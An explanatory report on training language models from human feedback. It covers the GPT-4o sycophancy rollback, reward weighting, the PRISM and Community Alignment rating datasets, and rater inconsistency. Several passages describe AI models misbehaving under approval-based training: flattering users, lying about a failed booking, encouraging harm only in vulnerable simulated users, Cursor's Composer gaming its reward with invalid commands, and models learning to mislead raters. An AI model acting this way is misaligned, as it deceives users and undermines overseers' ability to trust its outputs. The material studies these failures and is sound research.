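Businesses have different terms. Anthropic promises in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* not to train on customers' conversations by default, but an employee who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down can make that conversation available for training. The owners of an organization's account can turn the buttons off.

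### From release to rollback

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, trying to make better use of user feedback, improve ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and add newer data. A version called HH performed best in A/B tests, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

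OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

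OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, on May 2, OpenAI disclosed that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" made from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

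Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's reports describes the obvious test, which would be to train the same model again without the thumbs signal.

It's also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI described thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models in its first report, but presented it as an addition in its second. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. Both reports could be right if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, for example to choose training examples.

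The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The April changes therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy.

### How one reward can weaken another

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. It hasn't published the formula that combines them. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

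$$R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + \cdots$$

Here each $r$ is one signal's score for response $y$, and each $w$ is that signal's weight. The weights mean little unless the scores are on similar scales. If one signal runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, equal weights let the second dominate.

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid response points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The main reward model scores the candid response 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second model, which predicts thumbs up, scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the developer gives the main reward a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs-up prediction a weight of 0.3, the candid response gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the flattering one gets 0.62.

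Suppose a separate change, such as newer data, adds 0.05 to the flattering response's total. The last column of the table shows how often the model would give the flattering response if training reached the ideal described earlier, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and both responses equally likely at the start.

| Invented setup | Candid | Flattering | Flattering responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 |
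| Main reward and the separate change | 0.80 | 0.55 | 8 |
| Main reward and thumbs | 0.65 | 0.62 | 43 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.67 | 55 |

The main reward model prefers candor as strongly as before, but its preference now has less effect on the total. Each change alone would pass a test that checked only the model's more common response, but the combination would fail. In this example, adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal alone causes most of the shift away from candor, even though the candid response still scores higher.

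Han and colleagues published the reward weights from an experiment at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the three scores weren't simply added for every response. The researchers tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

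| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million responses. The model got some of them by saying "bye" more often, as the "bye" column shows. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight started ending conversations for no reason, and in one case it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

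HH tended to do the opposite and try to keep the conversation going. Developers who check only for the flaw another company found could easily miss flaws in their own models. The Love reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Meta relied on the other two reward models to correct for this.

### Why OpenAI's checks missed it

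Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on the harm a malicious user might cause. None of the tests that could hold up a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

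The A/B tests also looked good, but they were a weak check on this change because they measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal OpenAI had added to training. A model trained to get more thumbs up should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good. The daily return rate has a similar weakness, because people may come back to a chatbot for praise as well as for help.

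OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with the model, a test it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

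The decision was hard to get right at the time. Staff opinions are difficult to weigh against data from thousands of users, and letting a few employees veto every popular change would cause other problems. But the testers were checking for something the numbers didn't measure, so good numbers didn't address their concern.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested what happens when a model is trained on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they used Kahneman–Tversky optimization to make responses that got a thumbs up more likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

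In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with even the most extreme political views.

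The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. Background information in the prompt described the vulnerable users as gullible, but the result held without that description. Reviewers could easily miss this behavior, because if 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model also scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

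Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

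No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful responses would earn approval. They admit that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how common susceptible users are or how likely a commercial chatbot is to manipulate them. They do show that a small minority of such users can be enough for a model to learn to manipulate them, which matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The GPT-4o update was a milder failure and easier to notice, because the model flattered people in general.

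### Learning from what users write and do

User feedback has advantages over paid ratings. Users know what they wanted, which OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had to guess. Users also don't apply a company's guidelines, so their ratings can reveal where the guidelines are wrong. These ratings are on-policy and cost almost nothing.

Real users' requests are also more varied than those written by raters. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) measured how varied the requests in several datasets were. WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for Anthropic's early dataset, whose raters wrote their own prompts. HelpSteer2 scored 0.848, probably because most of its prompts also came from ChatGPT users. A developer can therefore get much of this variety by having paid raters judge responses to real users' prompts.

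A user's next message often shows what was wrong with a response, which a thumbs down does not. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% asked the model to try again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory responses using that feedback, then trained the model with DPO, with the rewrite as "chosen" and the original as "rejected". They dropped rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential because the conversations were so noisy.

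On four reasoning benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the users in that experiment were simulated and only pointed out which step was wrong. The WildChat experiment used real users' complaints, but these were originally about different text, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing.

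In programming, companies can learn from what users do with the model's work, without asking them to click a rating button. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers eventually left in the file. Another model first trimmed that code to the part needed at the moment of the suggestion. Programmers accepted 25.7% of the old model's suggestions and 35.7% after the training.

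In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

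Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. This is convincing for code, which often fails soon after someone runs it, but much less so for personal advice. A person whose bad business plan gets a glowing response may click thumbs up today and lose money a year later. Collecting ratings after the consequences are known could reduce this problem.

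### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It said it would let some users try updates early and comment on them, and would announce even small changes to its models.

OpenAI had also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the change. The choice of measure matters because HH had also done well on daily returns. The GPT-5 model released that month was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that by October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't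 connecting with users, and had circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

A 2026 case showed that OpenAI still had trouble predicting the effects of individual reward signals. One signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting favored responses that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. Gizmodo reports that these mentions then spread to responses outside that setting. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

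OpenAI's current terms allow it to train on any consumer conversation in which the user has clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The company hasn't disclosed whether it still uses these ratings directly as a reward, how much weight it gives them, or whether it removes those that seem to have been given for flattery.

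## PRISM and Community Alignment: ratings linked to known people

Most rating data, from rankings by InstructGPT's hand-picked raters to clicks by chatbot users, includes little information about who made each judgment. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record each rater's background with their judgments, so researchers can test whether a different group of people would have chosen differently.

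### What PRISM's participants did

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and score the responses. They recruited the participants through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

Two of the groups, with about 300 people each, roughly matched the UK and US populations by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The sample still leaned toward white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English. Some regional labels are misleading, since 94% of the Middle East group came from Israel.

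Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They rated the importance of several qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were between 86 and 89 for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, but only 54 for alignment with the participant's own values, on which opinions varied widely.

The participant then had six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people in their community would disagree on. In each conversation, up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The platform stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave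 two responses at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good.

Every score is stored with the model's name and a participant identifier that also appears in the survey file. A researcher who finds a low score for a response about abortion can therefore look up the rater's age, religion and stated values.

### How the results changed with who was asked

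Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone.

People's backgrounds also affected which models they liked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

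PRISM also simulated a developer who chooses one model for everyone by drawing a group of participants and picking the model they rated highest. It then measured how well the whole population liked that model. Small groups more often picked a poor model. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better models by the population's average rating, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

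The most popular model in the US sample was the top choice 45% of the time when it appeared with other models. That is well above the 25% expected from choosing at random among four, but people still chose another model more than half the time.

### When the responses are too alike

PRISM's raters were diverse, but they could only choose among the responses the models wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the models write only secular responses, the ratings can't reveal this difference, however many people take part.

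To find out how common the problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. One was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

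The analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular-rational values. The other is between survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's choices centered on the balanced responses but spread widely in every direction.

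The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that included only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values.

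The 41% figure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each participant saw only about 14 prompts relevant to the two contrasts, so someone with no consistent preference could get a fairly extreme score by chance. The evidence about the candidate responses doesn't have this weakness. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably broaden the range of values, because the wording varied more than the values did.

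### Asking for different responses

Zhang and colleagues solved much of the problem by instructing a model to give four responses at once that "represent diverse values", instead of asking it for one response four times. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

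They next tested whether models could learn different values from such sets. They made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts, differing only in where the candidate responses came from. The GPT-4o judge marked the response in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers trained models on these choices and measured how often the judge found the trained model's responses closer to the target than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after imitation training followed by DPO.

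| Target value | Llama, separate responses (%) | 21 models, separate responses (%) | Llama, asked for diverse values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

Giving one model a better instruction helped a great deal, far more than the slight gain from using 21 models. The diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of target value, model size and training method, though a few of the differences were small.

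This training used no human choices. The same AI judge labeled the data and graded the results, so the experiment can't show that people with traditional values would be happier with the trained model. But because the judge was the same for all three, the experiment does show that the ordinary candidate sets had too little variety for the training to work. A drawback of the new method is that responses written to differ from each other aren't what the model would normally write, so the ratings are less on-policy.

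### Community Alignment's raters

Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They were a separate group from the survey's 15,000 participants. A data vendor recruited them and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses came from this method and the fourth was Llama's default response.

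| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English (%) | 1 | 66 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts assigned to at least 10 raters | None | 2,582 |
| Judgment of each response | Score from 1 to 100 | Chosen or not chosen |

The shared prompts are the most useful addition, because researchers can see how different people judged the same responses. But Meta told the model that wrote these prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could bring up such subjects in their own prompts, though usually only one person judged the responses to each of those prompts.

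Meta tried to match the population of AI users in each country and reported how far it fell short. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the rating software. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. Meta ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

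### What pooling does to disagreement

Knowing who disagrees helps little if training merges all the judgments into one score. Suppose ten people rate a secular and a spiritual response to the message about a loss. Seven slightly prefer the secular one, and three strongly prefer the spiritual one.

| | Secular response | Spiritual response |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the seven | 70 | 65 |
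| Score from each of the three | 20 | 90 |
| Average score | 55 | 72.5 |
| People who prefer it | 7 | 3 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the ten choices scores the secular response higher by log(7/3), or 0.85. This difference does not reflect how little the seven cared. If training reached the ideal described in the first section, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and both responses equally likely at the start, the language model would write the secular response about 4,800 times as often as the other.

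Averaging the scores reverses the result, but it isn't clearly fairer, because the three raters may just use the ends of the scale more. Both methods also hide that there are two groups.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the data, such as the rater's religion or the instructions they followed. It proves that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

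The choice of candidate responses affects the pooled score as well as what the ratings can reveal. Suppose the example also includes two bland responses, and raters compare every pair equally often. Seven of the ten people rank the secular response first, the spiritual one second and the bland ones last. The other three put the spiritual response first and the secular one last. The secular response wins 70% of its comparisons against each of the other three responses. The spiritual response wins only 30% against the secular one but 100% against each bland one, an average of 77%. The reward model therefore gives the spiritual response the highest score, although seven of the ten people prefer the secular one. With the same preferences but no bland responses, the secular response would score highest.

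### Keeping more than one score

The reward model could instead predict a distribution of scores for each response. The secular response would then get a wide distribution, with some people near 70 and others near 20, and the developer could see that people disagreed about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where raters had followed two conflicting sets of instructions. Judging responses by the low end of their distributions made the reward model less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

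A second option is to model groups separately, and Coyne discusses two ways to do this. Jury learning predicts how each rater in the data would judge an item and lets the developer choose which people or groups count and in what proportion. The other method gives more weight during training to the groups the model currently serves worst. In the example, a rule that protected the worst-off group would choose the spiritual response, because its lowest score is 65, compared with 20 for the secular response. Someone still has to decide which groups to protect, and people who share a religion or nationality may disagree about almost everything else.

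Personal reward models learn what each user prefers instead of assigning people to groups. They need many judgments from the same person, so Community Alignment, with a median of 67 per rater, suits this research better than PRISM, with a median of 19. Personal reward models also carry the greatest risk of sycophancy. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the few simulated users who rewarded it. A personal reward model would make such targeting much easier.

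Many questions don't require any of this. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, and another correctly answered Cyril Ramaphosa. Even if some raters had preferred the first answer, a developer would have had no reason to preserve their view.

### Three roles for raters

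Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which help explain when pooling their ratings is appropriate. Raters can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or hold authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. The evidence role needs to be divided further, because finding out whether a statement is true is very different from finding out what a community thinks.

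| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own answers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By whether raters agree | Majority verdict is usually enough |
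| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement | By a rule people can accept as fair |

The right role for raters depends on the task. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers, medication doses to people who know about medicine, and offensiveness to a sample of the community. The authority role suits political controversies, where raters would decide whether a model should take a position or decline to answer. Developers should therefore collect these judgments separately, with different raters and instructions for each.

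The roles can also conflict within one project. If a company recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes people who disagree with its researchers, the remaining raters no longer represent the public. Coyne also warns that a company could present its raters as independent while keeping control of the result, and so appear less responsible for harm its model causes.

Community Alignment required raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which suits ratings used as evidence of people's views. Its attention tests also suit this use because they check whether raters read the responses, not whether they have a particular taste. In one example, a rater who asked for a science essay saw one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise.

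Neither dataset gives raters authority, because no developer agreed to follow their decisions. Kirk and colleagues admit this about PRISM, calling participation "thin" because they couldn't give participants power over the models that companies release. Coyne's proposal doesn't settle who has authority when separate groups decide on tone, accuracy and offensiveness and their results conflict. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should resolve such conflicts, but someone must still decide that.

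### Do the ratings reflect real preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack the preferences that all these methods assume they have. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

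The researchers propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a stable preference. Two of them, repeating an item and reversing the order of the responses, are already routine quality checks. The other two compare a rater's judgments when the same request is reworded, and across several items that involve the same value.

A rater may fail a test because they have no view, form one on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, or misread the task. None of the four tests detects raters who interpret a word differently but consistently, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

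To test PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. One of the 14 involved a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a participant scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

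It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM. The paper's main results give 136 inconsistent cases among 683 similar pairs (20%), but an appendix gives 24,138 among 43,933 (55%) for what it describes as the same thresholds.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. To test the effect of wording, the researchers compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

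### The 18.6% result

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured whether inconsistent raters affect the final verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group}}.$$

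The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the result toward lower harm scores rather than averaging out like random noise.

This conclusion depends on a questionable measure. If a rater gives a score of 100 to each of five prompts about cruelty to animals, ranging from mild to appalling, the variance is 0 and the rater counts as perfectly consistent. A second rater might score the same prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which is a variance of 800. If a random group of that person's ratings also has a variance of 800, the inconsistency is 1, the value the researchers associate with weak or absent preferences, even though the second rater may have read the prompts more carefully. The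 measure can therefore score people as more consistent because they rate everything in a theme as very harmful, which could explain part of the 13-point difference.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time and took a majority verdict. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half, compared with drawing from everyone. The paper doesn't show how these numbers lead to 18.6%. With only five raters, close cases can flip by chance. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects verdicts on harm, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

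### Noise or ambivalence

Some of the PRISM inconsistencies may simply reflect participants using the sliders to compare the responses shown together. After the first turn, participants scored two responses from the same model, and these could be identical. Someone who gave the same polite reply 100 and 50 may just have been picking one. In the first turn, someone whose ranking of responses was stable might still give a greeting 50 next to a warmer greeting and 100 next to a broken response.

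Other inconsistencies reflect real ambivalence. A person can reasonably see a neutral answer about a celebrity as both fair and evasive, and a reward model would be right to predict that person's rating with low confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth learning. A rater's choice is better treated as noise if it changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as which response appears on the left.

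Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish stable disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person, which pooled data can't do. For example, suppose 66% of all choices favor a secular response in each of two populations. In the first, 70% of people usually prefer it, 30% usually prefer the alternative, and everyone picks their usual favorite 90% of the time. In the second, every person is torn and picks the secular response 66% of the time. If each person answers twice, people in the first population will repeat their choice 82% of the time, and people in the second only 55%. Separate reward models for groups or individuals would make sense for the first population but would mostly fit noise in the second.

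Such tests are affordable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of a $5,000 job costs $250. Asking for a reason both times would also help, because a person who gives a different good reason for each answer is probably ambivalent. A "no preference" button would spare people from inventing an opinion, though some might use it to avoid difficult judgments.

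### The privacy cost

Linking ratings to backgrounds makes it easier to identify the raters. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with identifiers, checked the text for personal information, obtained consent and let participants withdraw their data. The dataset's terms of use forbid trying to identify anyone. The researchers say that a risk of identification remains, and withdrawing data doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

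Removing names isn't enough to keep PRISM's participants anonymous. PRISM has about 900 participants in 36 countries outside the UK and the US, or 25 per country on average. Dividing 25 people by gender and five age groups leaves two or three in each category, and adding religion or education will often leave one. Someone who knows that a colleague took part could find that person's record and read what the colleague wrote about their employer.

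Community Alignment has more people in each country than PRISM, but Meta also asked them about their political orientation. Meta told raters to leave out identifying details but also to talk about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and it's hard to do both well.

Raters with an unusual combination of nationality, religion and age are the easiest to identify. They are also the people these datasets are most meant to include, since pooling the ratings would hide their perspectives. Researchers can reduce the risk of identification by publishing broad categories, such as region instead of country, and by giving full profiles only to those who sign an agreement.

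A platform needs only a random identifier for each person to test whether their answers are stable or to train a personal reward model. It needs to know people's backgrounds to check whether its sample is representative and whether a model serves some groups worse than others. For those checks, it could store survey answers separately from conversations and publish results only for groups above a minimum size.

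## Platforms designed for alignment research

Data vendors mainly serve companies that want better products. In 2022, two recent graduates considered starting a company to serve researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They expected vendors to neglect small, unusual projects that needed especially careful people to judge, for example, how true a statement is or whether a scientific study is sound. They also hoped to understand the experiments well enough to settle small questions without asking the researchers.

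The pair spent about half the summer on the idea and interviewed around 15 alignment researchers. They asked concrete questions about current projects, because people will readily call a service important without buying it. Collecting human data turned out to be laborious. One person at OpenAI estimated that it took 60% of the team's effort on WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. Another researcher's team had spent a month screening raters, writing test questions and adjusting instructions, and would have paid about three times its current price for much better feedback.

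But a new vendor couldn't have removed most of this work. One researcher said explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task without help, and many saw repeatedly changing the task as part of the research. Surge AI already handled complicated tasks fairly well, and the researcher who would have paid triple hadn't tried it. No lab said human data was its main bottleneck, and some were building their own teams. The pair imagined that even an unusually successful company would have a staff of about ten after five years, so they dropped the idea. Their interviews were decent evidence of what researchers would have bought in 2022, but not of whether better ratings would make models safer.

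80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, argued for the same kind of work for a reason that depended less on current demand. Several proposed alignment methods need people to do tasks that ordinary preference rating doesn't involve, such as judging whether a critique of an argument is good, splitting a hard question into easier ones, or finding inputs that make a model behave badly. It argued that AI companies are more likely to adopt these methods, once researchers know which ones work, if the software and trained people already exist. It also warned that the work could make things worse, and that people who do it must be ready to turn projects down.

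A commenter on the 2022 plan thought that vendors mainly lacked speed. They usually returned a batch of labels after a few hours, whereas methods such as debate, in which models argue before a human judge, need people to respond while the model is running. The commenter suggested leaving recruitment to Surge or Scale and building reusable software for these rapid exchanges between people and models.

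Vendors have since filled much of the gap in skills. Surge had no real pool of medical experts in 2022, but its subsidiary now advertises for them, and Mercor supplies doctors, lawyers and researchers. Some of the gap in software remains. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited raters through Prolific but built their own rating platform because general survey tools weren't detailed enough for their experiments.

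### Raters reward what convinces them

The central problem with ratings is that people can only reward what convinces them, and skilled raters and fast software don't solve it. A model trained on their approval can earn higher ratings by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separated the two by using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and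 write their own tests. For each task, raters judged responses to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
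| Reading, votes from Arena | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes for both models in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

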